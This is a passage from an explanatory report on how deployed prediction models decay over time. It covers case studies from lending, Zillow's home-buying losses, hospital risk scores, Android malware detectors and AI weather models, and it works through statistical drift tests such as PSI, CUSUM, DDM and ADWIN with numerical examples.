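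Zillow remained exposed after closing the business because it had already signed contracts for more houses. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Binding times had also grown, much as the duration of SVB's mortgage securities had, because Zillow could not renovate homes as fast as it bought them and the backlog delayed resales.

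Zillow's write-downs for all of 2021 totaled $407.9 million, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). The segment that contained its home-buying business lost $881 million before tax.

Barton's main reason for closing was that forecasting errors had been far more volatile than Zillow had thought possible. He also said a larger business would need too much capital for too little return, and that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. He mentioned the pandemic and the unprecedented price rise that followed, but thought it naive to assume such disruptions would not recur.

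Drift probably contributed to the failure of Zillow's forecasting model, but it does not look like slow drift. A model that lags behind a slow trend tends to err in one direction. Zillow's forecasts were too low in one quarter, too high soon afterwards, and then too low again, as homes sold for more than Zillow expected and fourth-quarter write-downs came to only $93 million. According to Zillow's shareholder letter of February 2023, mortgage rates nearly doubled in the first half of 2022. Zillow was already selling off its homes by then, so the rise cannot explain the closure.

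Buchak and colleagues offer a different explanation, adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are those being offered too much. Suppose two houses look identical in the data, but one is worth $285,000 and the other $315,000 because of features only the owners know. If an iBuyer offers $300,000 for each, its average error is zero. But if only the owner of the cheaper house accepts, the firm overpays by $15,000 on the house it buys. Errors on individual houses therefore do not average out as they would in a random sample.

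The problem gets worse in a hot market. When an ordinary sale is quick, owners of good houses have little reason to accept a discount for speed. Buchak and colleagues simulated a market in which houses typically sell in 30 days instead of 90. The iBuyers' market share fell almost to zero, and about 80% of the purchases that had passed their screening were of low quality. By June 2021, the median listing found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. The model implies that iBuyers should have bought fewer homes. Other iBuyers apparently did so in late 2021, while Zillow kept expanding. Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about why.

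Investors who sued Zillow alleged that the company had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster, according to *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). The project allegedly added "overlays" to the prices produced by Zillow's algorithm and analysts. Midpage's case summary, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, puts the alleged increase at four to eight percentage points above the algorithm's recommendation. It adds that Zillow allegedly cut payments to contractors, some of whom then refused work, which contributed to the renovation backlog.

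Zillow's result per home worsened by about 12 points between the second and fourth quarters. If the overlays were as large as alleged and applied to every home sold in the fourth quarter but to none in the second, they would account for a third to two-thirds of the decline. This is a rough estimate, and the allegations have not been proved at trial. In October 2026 the company accepted a $212.5 million settlement, which still needs court approval, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*.

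The public evidence doesn't show how much each of the three causes contributed. However, other iBuyers faced the same market and bought more cautiously, which suggests that Zillow's decision to expand mattered at least as much as any drift in its model. The case therefore shows how binding decisions turn forecasting errors into losses, but it is a poor example of slow drift.

### Where the comparison with bonds breaks down

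Readers of SVB's accounts could find its losses because bonds have market prices. A credit model has no market price that reflects how well it will work at higher interest rates, so its owner has to estimate the damage. In the loan example, the outcomes needed for a direct estimate arrive a year late.

A bank can also hedge its bonds with a standard contract, the interest-rate swap, which exchanges the fixed payments it receives for floating ones and passes much of its rate risk to someone else. No standard contract pays out when a lender's model becomes inaccurate. The lender could use a swap to bet on higher rates, but it would need to know R′ to size the bet.

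There is also no agreed unit of sensitivity for models. Duration means the same thing for every bond, so a bank can average the durations of thousands of bonds, weighted by value. But a credit model may be sensitive to unemployment and a crop model to rainfall, and their owners may measure losses differently. The Federal Reserve guidance gives portfolio size as an example of how to measure a model's exposure, which is like reporting a bond portfolio's value without its duration. Two models may each govern $1 billion of loans, but a rise in interest rates would ruin one model and barely affect the other.

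An ordinary bond's duration shrinks as it approaches maturity, and its price returns to face value if the issuer pays in full. A model has no maturity date, so its error can keep growing for as long as the environment keeps changing and the organisation keeps using the model.

The most important difference is that an organisation can retrain its model on recent data to reduce the error on future decisions, while a bank cannot rewrite the terms of a bond it owns. But retraining doesn't change loans already made or houses already bought, and the model can learn only from outcomes that are already known. If the lender in the example retrained in month 19, the newest cohort it could use would be the one from month 7, which defaulted at 9.12%. A model that matched this rate exactly would still underestimate the default rate on loans made in month 19 by 1.92 percentage points.

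## How fast deployed models decay: measurements from several fields

Real models decay much less evenly than the one in the loan example, where the default rate rose by the same amount every month. Some hospital models rank patients almost as well with ten-year-old training data as with recent data, while malware detectors can miss half of all new malware within three years of training.

Most of these figures come from reconstructions, in which researchers train a model on the early years of old records and test it on later ones. Results from models in daily use are scarcer. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors the 17 radiology algorithms it has released since 2019, and notes that few such reports exist.

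### What the 91% figure means

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues studied four common types of model: ridge regression (a form of linear regression), random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. They tested each type on 32 datasets covering flight delays at 15 US airports, the closing prices of 11 stocks, patient delays at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset.

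For each pair, they simulated thousands of deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it on data from a random later date. They then divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled. All the models started out well, explaining roughly 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes.

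Errors followed several patterns over time. Some rose slowly and steadily. Others stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network worked well for a year before it began to fail, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. In a third group, the typical error remained low but the gap between good and bad cases widened. Some errors also followed a yearly cycle, which was stronger when a weather model had only three months of training data. For some models of patient delays and weather, errors hardly changed over several years.

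The 91% is hard to interpret because Vela and colleagues do not say how much the error had to rise for a pair to count as degraded. Airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 datasets, and large US stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the 128 pairs amount to far fewer independent tests. Stock prices are especially hard for random forests, which average outcomes from their training data and so can't predict a price higher than any in that data. If the share price keeps climbing, their error is bound to grow. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI tools for examining tissue samples, cautions that the 91% does not estimate how many of those tools will degrade.

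Vela and colleagues also argue that data drift cannot fully explain their results and that ageing is a separate phenomenon, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A dataset without abrupt changes can still contain a gradual change in P(Y|X). If the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes stayed the same, so would a fixed model's expected error, so a lasting rise in error means that distribution has changed. More usefully, they found that the same change can ruin one model and barely affect another. An organisation that can't prevent drift can therefore still reduce its exposure by choosing a different type of model.

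### Why medical models keep their ranking and lose their calibration

Many medical models estimate the log-odds of an outcome as a baseline plus a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients in the Silesian registry from 2010 to 2020, calls a change in the baseline "level drift" and a change in the weights "structural drift".

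Suppose better care lowers every patient's log-odds of dying by 0.5. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% now has a true risk of about 29%, and one with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of about 6%. The ranking of patients stays the same, as it did for the LendingClub loans, so AUROC hardly changes. The hospital can correct the model by adjusting only its baseline. Structural drift can put patients in the wrong order, and then the hospital has to re-estimate the model's weights.

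In the Silesian data, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between the earlier and later years. These changes partly offset one another, so the model as a whole showed only level drift and its ranking held up.

Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same pattern in US veterans' hospitals. She compared seven types of regression and machine learning model that predicted acute kidney injury in hospital and death within 30 days of admission. All of them kept their ability to rank patients but became less well calibrated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives figures for the kidney models, which Davis and her colleagues trained on admissions from 2003 and tested on later ones up to 2012. AUROC stayed around 0.75, while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7%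 to 6.2% and the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

The same article describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, the average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model overestimated deaths by a factor of 1.4 in 2001 and 2.7 in 2011. The formula did not change, so its predictions rose because patients looked riskier by the factors it measures. A surgeon with an average record in 2011 would have seemed excellent compared with the model's predictions.

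In two more recent studies, researchers froze a model and applied it to later surveys. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a 2016 model of severe tooth loss ranked people almost as well in 2024, but it predicted about a quarter more cases than there were. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, a 2015 score kept its ability to rank people through 2023, but its calibration moved back and forth. It overestimated the number of suicide attempts by 21% in 2017, was about right in 2021, and was 11% too high in 2023. Comparing only 2015 and 2017 would have wrongly suggested that calibration was declining steadily.

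### Hospital studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses what nurses record on arrival to predict whether a patient at an emergency department in Perth, Australia, will need a hospital bed. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

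AUROC was 0.860 at the start and averaged 0.875 in the test years, so the model appeared to improve, but AUROC can rise just because the patients become more varied and so easier to tell apart. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.012 to 0.047. A hospital would add up the probabilities to decide how many beds to prepare, and this total was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, after being almost exactly right in 2016 and 2017. Roughly 62 of the department's 208 or so daily visits led to admission, so the error was about 12% of the beds needed.

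The original model did about as well as regularly retrained versions in 2018 and fell furthest behind in 2022 and 2023, so a one-year test would have missed most of the decay. The worst quarter was early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. The figures therefore combine the effects of slow drift and the COVID-19 wave, and they come from only one hospital.

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients on their chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to patient records from 2016 to 2020. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false positives.

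It would be natural to conclude that the score had become worse at finding high-risk patients, but the published figures suggest otherwise. The top 10% contained about 48% of all the patients who were later admitted or died, both in 2016 and in 2020. What changed was the share of all patients with such an outcome, which fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If the score had kept finding exactly the same proportion of them as in 2016, the share in the top 10% would still have fallen to

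0.484 × 2.97% ÷ 0.10 ≈ 14.4%

Almost the entire decline therefore comes from there being fewer cases to find, probably because people stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic. This would also explain why the drift did not shrink when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the variables that had shifted most or mattered most to its predictions.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* compares ten models trained on data from public hospitals in Hong Kong, one for each year from 2008 to 2017. The researchers tested all ten on the same patients from 2018, so differences in the mix of test patients could not distort the comparison. The model trained on the oldest data had an AUROC of 0.852 and the one trained on the newest had 0.878, but the model trained on 2013 data had the highest, at 0.881.

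A few medical models appear to decay much faster. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports an AUROC of 0.924 on data from 2020 to 2023 and 0.586 in 2024, where 0.5 would be guessing. But the 2024 test had just 60 cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.70. The share of infections resistant to all drugs also halved between the two periods. The 0.924 may also have been too high, because it comes from cross-validation, which can train a model on later cases and test it on earlier ones.

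Loss of calibration doesn't always lead to worse decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found some loss of calibration in models for delirium and sepsis, but no effect on their clinical usefulness. If a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it will treat a patient with a predicted risk of 40% whether the true risk is 30% or 40%. In Perth, by contrast, each error in the probabilities directly affected the number of beds.

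### Malware detectors and the trouble with random tests

An Android malware detector uses an app's code, permissions or behaviour to predict whether the app is malicious. Researchers usually report its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). The F1 score is high only if both are high.

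In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked why published detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99 when malware was still a problem. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and used them to test two well-known detectors. First they used ten-fold cross-validation. They split all the apps at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. Then they trained the detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on those from 2015 and 2016.

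| Detector | F1, random split | F1, time order |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs, which explains much of the difference. If a family of 50 variants first appears in 2016, a random split puts about 45 of them in the training data, and the detector easily recognises the other five. A real detector from 2014 would have been trained on none of them. The random split therefore hides the decay, because it mostly tests the detector on families it was trained on.

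Pendlebury and colleagues also found subtler mistakes. If the harmless apps in a dataset are newer than the malicious ones, the detector can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones. If a test set contains a far higher share of malware than users meet in practice, precision goes up without any improvement in the detector. The best published result for MaMaDroid came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious, while estimates of the real share range from 6% to about 19%.

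They proposed three rules. All training apps must be older than all test apps, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. To sum up a detector's performance over N months, they use the area under its performance curve:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ ½ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]

Here f(k) is the score in month k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.80 + 0.45) / 2, or about 0.63. Over 24 months, a deep-learning detector had an AUT of 0.64, DREBIN 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. MaMaDroid had looked like the best of the three in the original papers.

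Later studies cover longer periods. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, and the best of them, LightGBM, did as follows:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
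| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

False alarms became rarer as the detector got worse. Users complain about false alarms but may not notice missed malware, so a company that relied on complaints might have thought its detector was improving.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, trained detectors on apps from 2013 and found a similar collapse. For XGBoost, another tree-based model, the ranking deteriorated less than the F1 score. Using features of the app's code and declared permissions, it had an F1 score of only 31.5% on apps from 2018 to 2025, but its AUROC was still 0.85. It often gave malicious apps higher scores than harmless ones, but most malicious apps no longer reached the cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught more malware but also caused more false alarms.

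Adversaries cause much of this drift. Malware authors rewrite their programs to get past detectors, whereas patients do not change their symptoms to fool a hospital's model. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, malware that scrambles its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. This drift has no natural end, because every improvement in detection gives malware authors a new reason to change their code. But a detector would go out of date even if nobody tried to evade it, because harmless apps change too. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 values than those of malware, probably because programmers had adopted new tools and Android had changed.

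The speed of the decay is much less certain than its direction. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained the same detectors on different years and tested each on the following year. On one dataset, the AUT of a detector called DeepDrebin was 0.69, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.82 in four successive tests. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could report rapid decay (the third) or very little (the fourth), which Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". The results also depend on the dataset. Their most consistent detector averaged 0.91 on one dataset and 0.72 on another from largely the same years, although both followed the three rules.

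Updating helps, but it doesn't stop the decay. When Kamol and colleagues gave a detector 400 newly labelled apps every month, its F1 score still fell from 96% on the 2014 apps to 71% on those from 2018 to 2025. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also concludes that detectors may be inconsistent over time even with retraining.

### Weather models in a warmer climate

AI weather models learn from past weather, so global warming takes them outside their training data. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them: AIFS from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and Pangu-Weather from Huawei. All three learned mainly from weather between 1979 and 2017 or 2018.

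The researchers made a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4°C colder than 2023 and stood in for the pre-industrial climate. The 2049 data came from a physics-based climate simulation and were about 1.5°C warmer than 2023.

The forecasts' typical error in temperature near the ground was about as large in 2049 as in 2023. It was larger in 1955, but the forecasts were still useful. Rackow and colleagues suggest that the processes that shape the weather over a few days change little as the climate warms. In the terms used for the loan models, the inputs shift but P(Y|X) stays mostly the same.

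However, the forecasts tended to drift towards the climate of the training years. In the 2049 test, AIFS became too cold by 0.04°C per forecast day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07°C. Pangu-Weather also cools by 0.03°C a day in the present climate, so the warmer climate seems to account for about 0.04°C a day in both models. In the 1955 test, AIFS and GraphCast instead became 0.3°C too warm over ten days. GraphCast had almost no average bias in 2049, but only because cold errors over land offset warm errors over the tropical oceans.

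A bias of this size barely changes the usual error score because, as in the loan example, squaring gives small biases little weight. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 2°C, a bias of 0.4°C raises the root-mean-square error only from 2.00°C to 2.04°C. The bias doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to take a coat, but an energy company that adds up a year of forecasts to estimate heating demand would get a consistently wrong answer, like the hospital that added up probabilities.

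The test may have been somewhat too easy because the simulation of 2049 uses ECMWF's own physics model, and engineers had fine-tuned AIFS and GraphCast on data from that model. Rackow and colleagues suspect this explains why AIFS did better in the first two days of its 2049 forecasts than in 2023. All three AI models' forecasts became much too cold over the Weddell Sea near Antarctica, where the simulation had lost ice. Rackow and colleagues point to the models' lack of information about sea ice.

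### Language models and agents

Systems built on large general-purpose models may age more slowly, since they don't depend on one narrow dataset. *Moirae* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that run an Android app, observe what it does and judge whether it is malicious, without training on labelled malware. On apps from 2017 to 2021, its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, while the accuracy of CL-Malware, a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 61.5%. *MARD* (2026), a similar system, kept its F1 score above 84% over the same five years, while CL-Malware's accuracy fell to 71% despite regular updates.

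The comparison gives the agents an unfair advantage, though. The conventional detector in *Moirae* had no training data from after 2016. The general-purpose models behind such agents are much newer, and their training data almost certainly include security reports about malware from 2017 to 2021. This breaks the rule that training data must be older than test data. A fair test would use only apps released after the model's training cutoff.

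Still, the agents might plausibly last longer. *MARD* attributes its stability to reasoning about what an app is meant to do, whereas older detectors match surface features of the code. An app that secretly sends a user's passwords to a stranger is malicious however its code is written. But the agents can miss programs that hide their harmful behaviour until particular conditions arise, which is why *Moirae* caught only about 77% of the malware from 2021.

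A language model's built-in knowledge also stops at the date when its training data end. *Dyport*, a benchmark for systems that propose new biomedical hypotheses, used a similar cutoff. It tested several models with training data up to 2015 on discoveries from 2016 to 2022, and the accuracy of all of them gradually fell.

Search tools solve part of this problem. A language model with web access can look up today's interest rate or the manual for the latest version of a software library. But a model trained on borrower data from years of steady rates still lacks a good estimate of how rates affect defaults. Search also helps only when the system uses it, and a coding assistant may write a call to a function that no longer exists without checking the manual.

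Frequent new releases keep the training data recent, but when a provider replaces the model behind a service, the outputs can change overnight without any drift in the environment. Suppose a company passes a customer's message to a human whenever the model rates its urgency above 0.7. If the new version ranks messages better but gives lower scores overall, the cut-off is no longer calibrated, and fewer urgent messages will reach a human. If the provider doesn't announce the change, the company has no reason to retest its cut-off.

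### Which systems decay slowly and which quickly

AUROC makes a rough comparison possible, since several of the studies report it:

| System | AUROC at the start | AUROC later | Approximate loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent suicide attempts | 0.859 (2015) | 0.852–0.860 (2017–2023) | none |
| Severe tooth loss | 0.864 (2016) | 0.850 (2024) | 0.002 |
| Deaths in intensive care, Hong Kong | 0.878 (newest training data) | 0.852 (nine years older) | 0.003 |
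| Android malware, LightGBM | 0.996 (2013–2014) | 0.741 (2016–2017) | 0.085 |

By this measure, the malware detector decayed about thirty times as fast as the intensive-care model. The exact ratio is unreliable because the malware results vary so much with the choice of data, but the gap is far too large to be explained by lucky timing. A gap is also to be expected, because old age and organ failure are still dangerous, as they were in 2008, and nobody tries to disguise them the way people disguise malware. The relation between inputs and outcomes is even more stable for the weather models, because the laws of physics don't change.

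Calibration decays differently because it depends on how common the outcome is. Better surgery, a new treatment policy or a pandemic can quickly change the outcome rate without changing how patients rank by risk.

A finding of no decay may not hold when conditions change. The veterans' risk score showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and the Veterans Health Administration put it into service in January 2019. Testing in those calm years could not show how the score would perform in the pandemic, which began a little over a year after the score entered service.

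## Detecting slow drift with statistical tests

A drift test compares current data with a reference window, a stretch of past data that represents normal conditions. Several standard tests can detect slow drift if the reference window stays fixed, but they may never raise an alarm if the window moves forward every month, because the reference then drifts along with the data.

### Comparing two samples of an input

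In credit scoring, the usual drift measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the values of an input, such as income, into bins and works out the share of cases in each bin, qᵢ for the reference window and pᵢ for the current data. The index is

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Any change in a bin's share, up or down, increases the PSI, while an unchanged bin adds nothing. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Some users use a different upper threshold, such as the 0.2 given in *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI.

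The PSI measures only changes in P(X). It is 0.42 for the covariate shift in the first loan example, which left the model's probabilities correct, and zero for the concept drift, which made them wrong.

The usual PSI limits are also the same for every sample size. Two random samples differ by chance even if nothing has changed. According to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), with n and m cases in the two samples and B bins, the PSI of an unchanged population is approximately (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average is about (1/n + 1/m)(B − 1). For ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, that average is 0.18, so the PSI of a stable population would usually exceed the 0.1 limit. With a million cases in each sample, a PSI of just 0.00004 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

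*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes replacing the fixed limits with a hypothesis test. It also warns that a rare category can dominate the PSI, but its example is unconvincing, because a category that grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of bad borrowers adds only about 0.006. An empty bin, however, makes the PSI infinite.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every value x, it compares the share of cases at or below x in the two samples. The test statistic is the largest gap between these shares. With n cases in each sample, the statistic is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). The test requires values with a natural order, so it suits incomes better than a category such as whether a customer applied online or by phone.

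### An input that moves by 0.01 standard deviations a month

Suppose one of a model's inputs follows a bell curve whose mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations a month while its spread stays the same, and an analyst compares each month's data with the previous month's. After five years the mean has moved by 0.6 standard deviations, a large change.

With n cases a month, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of √(2/n), so the ratio of a 0.01 drift to the standard error is 0.01/√(2/n). The table shows this ratio, the drift's effect on the other two measures, and the limits for a 5% test.

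| Comparison of adjacent months | 1,000 cases a month | 1,000,000 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the mean, in standard errors | 0.22 (limit 1.96) | 7.1 (limit 1.96) |
| KS gap due to drift | 0.004 (limit 0.061) | 0.004 (limit 0.0019) |
| PSI due to drift | 0.0001 (limit 0.034) | 0.0001 (limit 0.00003) |

With 1,000 cases, sampling noise hides the drift. The analyst would need about 80,000 cases a month for the drift to reach even two standard errors. With a million cases, all three tests raise an alarm almost every month, starting with the first, when the mean has moved by 0.01 standard deviations. At either sample size, the result does not depend on whether the drift harms the model.

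*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift monitoring, explains that the smaller a shift is relative to the variance, the more data a test needs to find it. According to the survey, detectors will therefore miss some drifts, but very mild drifts usually do less damage. That reasoning is sensible for a single small change, but a slow drift consists of dozens of such changes in the same direction, so a test that misses each of them misses a large cumulative change.

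### Fixed and rolling reference windows

Now suppose the analyst compares each month with the training data instead. For two bell curves of equal spread, the PSI with very fine bins equals the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. After t months, the PSI is (0.01t)². This comparison therefore does trigger an alarm, though late, when the PSI passes 0.1 after about 32 months. The PSI reaches 0.25 after 50 months. Coarser bins and sampling noise shift these dates by a few months.

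With a rolling reference window, by contrast, the measured gap does not grow as the drift continues. If the analyst compares each month with the average of the previous twelve, the reference always lags 6.5 months behind, so the gap stays at 0.065 standard deviations and the PSI due to drift at about 0.004. After ten years the input would have moved by 1.2 standard deviations, and its PSI against the training data would be about 1.4, nearly six times the upper limit, but the monthly PSI would still be roughly the same as in the second year.

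In Webb and colleagues' terms, a rolling reference window measures the rate of drift, while a fixed one measures its magnitude. A rolling window moves with the data, so it hides slow drift. A growing window, which starts at a fixed date and includes all later data, falls in between. Its average moves half as fast as the input, so the PSI takes about twice as long to reach 0.1 as it does with a fixed window.

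There are still good reasons to refresh the reference:

- **Seasons:** a shop's customers in December differ from those in its training data from spring, and a fixed reference would cause an alarm every winter.
- **Harmless change:** inflation raises incomes in money terms year after year. If the model adjusts for this, a fixed reference keeps producing alarms about a change that needs no response.
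- **Retraining:** once engineers have fitted a new model to newer data, the old reference no longer describes what the model learned.

Stale data can also cause repeated alarms about a drift that the organisation has already dealt with. The detector in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore discards older data after every alarm. Its reference window moves only after an alarm, rather than on a fixed schedule.

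Some of these needs can be met without a rolling window. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes seasonal effects and leaves twelve months of drift, or 0.12 standard deviations. With 1,000 cases a month, that is 2.7 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. But this comparison still misses drift from more than a year ago, because the earlier month already includes it. An organisation can avoid this by keeping the original training data as a second reference until it replaces the model.

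One system can also use the two kinds of window for different purposes. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in large e-commerce operations, uses a moving reference on one dataset and a fixed one on another. It reports that the fixed reference requires substantially less computation, so a fixed window can reduce computation as well as being better at finding slow drift.

### Adding up small deviations

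Testing each month separately wastes information. Seven months that are all slightly too high are much stronger evidence than one. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds the deviations together:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the deviation of month t from a fixed baseline, and k is an allowance that the analyst subtracts every month so that random noise doesn't build up. The sum never falls below zero, so a long run of low values doesn't delay detection of a later rise. The test raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls.

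Take the same input with 1,000 cases a month, and express its deviations in standard errors of a monthly average. One standard error is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032 standard deviations, so the drift adds 0.316 standard errors a month. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Ignoring noise, and assuming the analyst knows the baseline exactly, the sum develops as follows:

| Month | Deviation x_t | Sum S_t |
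|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 1.90 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 2.21 | 5.54 |

The alarm sounds in month 7. With these settings, a stable input causes a false alarm about once in 930 months. A test of single months with equally rare false alarms requires a deviation of 3.07 standard errors, which the drift reaches in month 10, three months later. The fixed reference matters more than the cumulative sum, because neither test would ever detect the drift with a rolling reference. Each month-to-month change is only 0.22 standard errors, which is less than k, so a cumulative sum of these changes would stay at zero.

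The baseline must be accurate. If the analyst estimates it from a single month of 1,000 cases, it could easily be wrong by one standard error. The sum would then rise by 0.5 a month without any drift and raise a false alarm in month 11. A baseline from three years of data has an error about one-sixth as large. Even then, although false alarms are rare for any one input, an organisation that monitors 100 independent inputs this way should expect one about every nine months.

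### Detectors that watch the model's errors

Many detectors track the model's mistakes instead of its inputs. They can find concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but only once the true outcomes are known.

After every case, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, computes p, the share of wrong predictions since monitoring began. The standard error of p is s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases so far. If the model is stable, p settles and s shrinks. DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min.

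ADWIN (adaptive windowing), from 2007, chooses its own window length. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it drops the oldest data. In a simple version for values between 0 and 1, the limit is

ε = √[ln(4/δ′) / (2m)], with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ cases, and δ′ is the tolerated false-alarm rate divided by the number of cases in the window. The window grows while the data look stable, which makes the test more sensitive to small differences. This gives ADWIN a better chance of detecting slow drift than a rolling window of fixed length.

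Suppose a model starts with an error rate of 10%, which rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the lender learns the outcome of 1,000 cases every month without delay. Ignoring noise, the detectors compare as follows:

| Detector | Month of alarm | True error rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum with a known baseline of 10% | 14 | 11.4% |
| DDM | about 28 | 12.8% |
| ADWIN, simple version, with a false-alarm setting of 0.002 | 53 | 15.3% |

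DDM is slow because its average includes all the good early months, so in month 28 the average is still only about 11.5%. ADWIN is even slower because it has no trusted baseline and its limit allows for the many splits it tries. A refinement that uses the observed variance raises an alarm at least a year sooner. The three settings produce false alarms at different rates, so the table illustrates how the methods work but does not rank them.

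Error rates also miss part of the damage, since they record only whether a prediction was right or wrong. Lu and colleagues propose a prediction-uncertainty index, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Suppose a model gave a 90% chance of repayment to borrowers who did repay, and later gives only 60% to similar borrowers who also repay. Both predictions are right at a cut-off of 50%, so the error rate stays the same, but the index rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

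Their detector puts all wrong predictions in one bin of a histogram and divides the correct ones among several others. It then uses a chi-square test to compare older and newer data at every possible dividing point since the last alarm. They prove that if two such histograms are identical, the error rates are too, but the histograms can differ even when the error rates are equal. The histogram can therefore reveal changes that don't show up in the error rate, but building it still requires the true outcomes.

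### Statistical and practical significance

Large samples make almost any change statistically significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender whose customers were 50% men when it built its model and 50.5% men in a later sample of 100,000. Many banks score more customers than that. The KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though hardly any lender would consider the change important.

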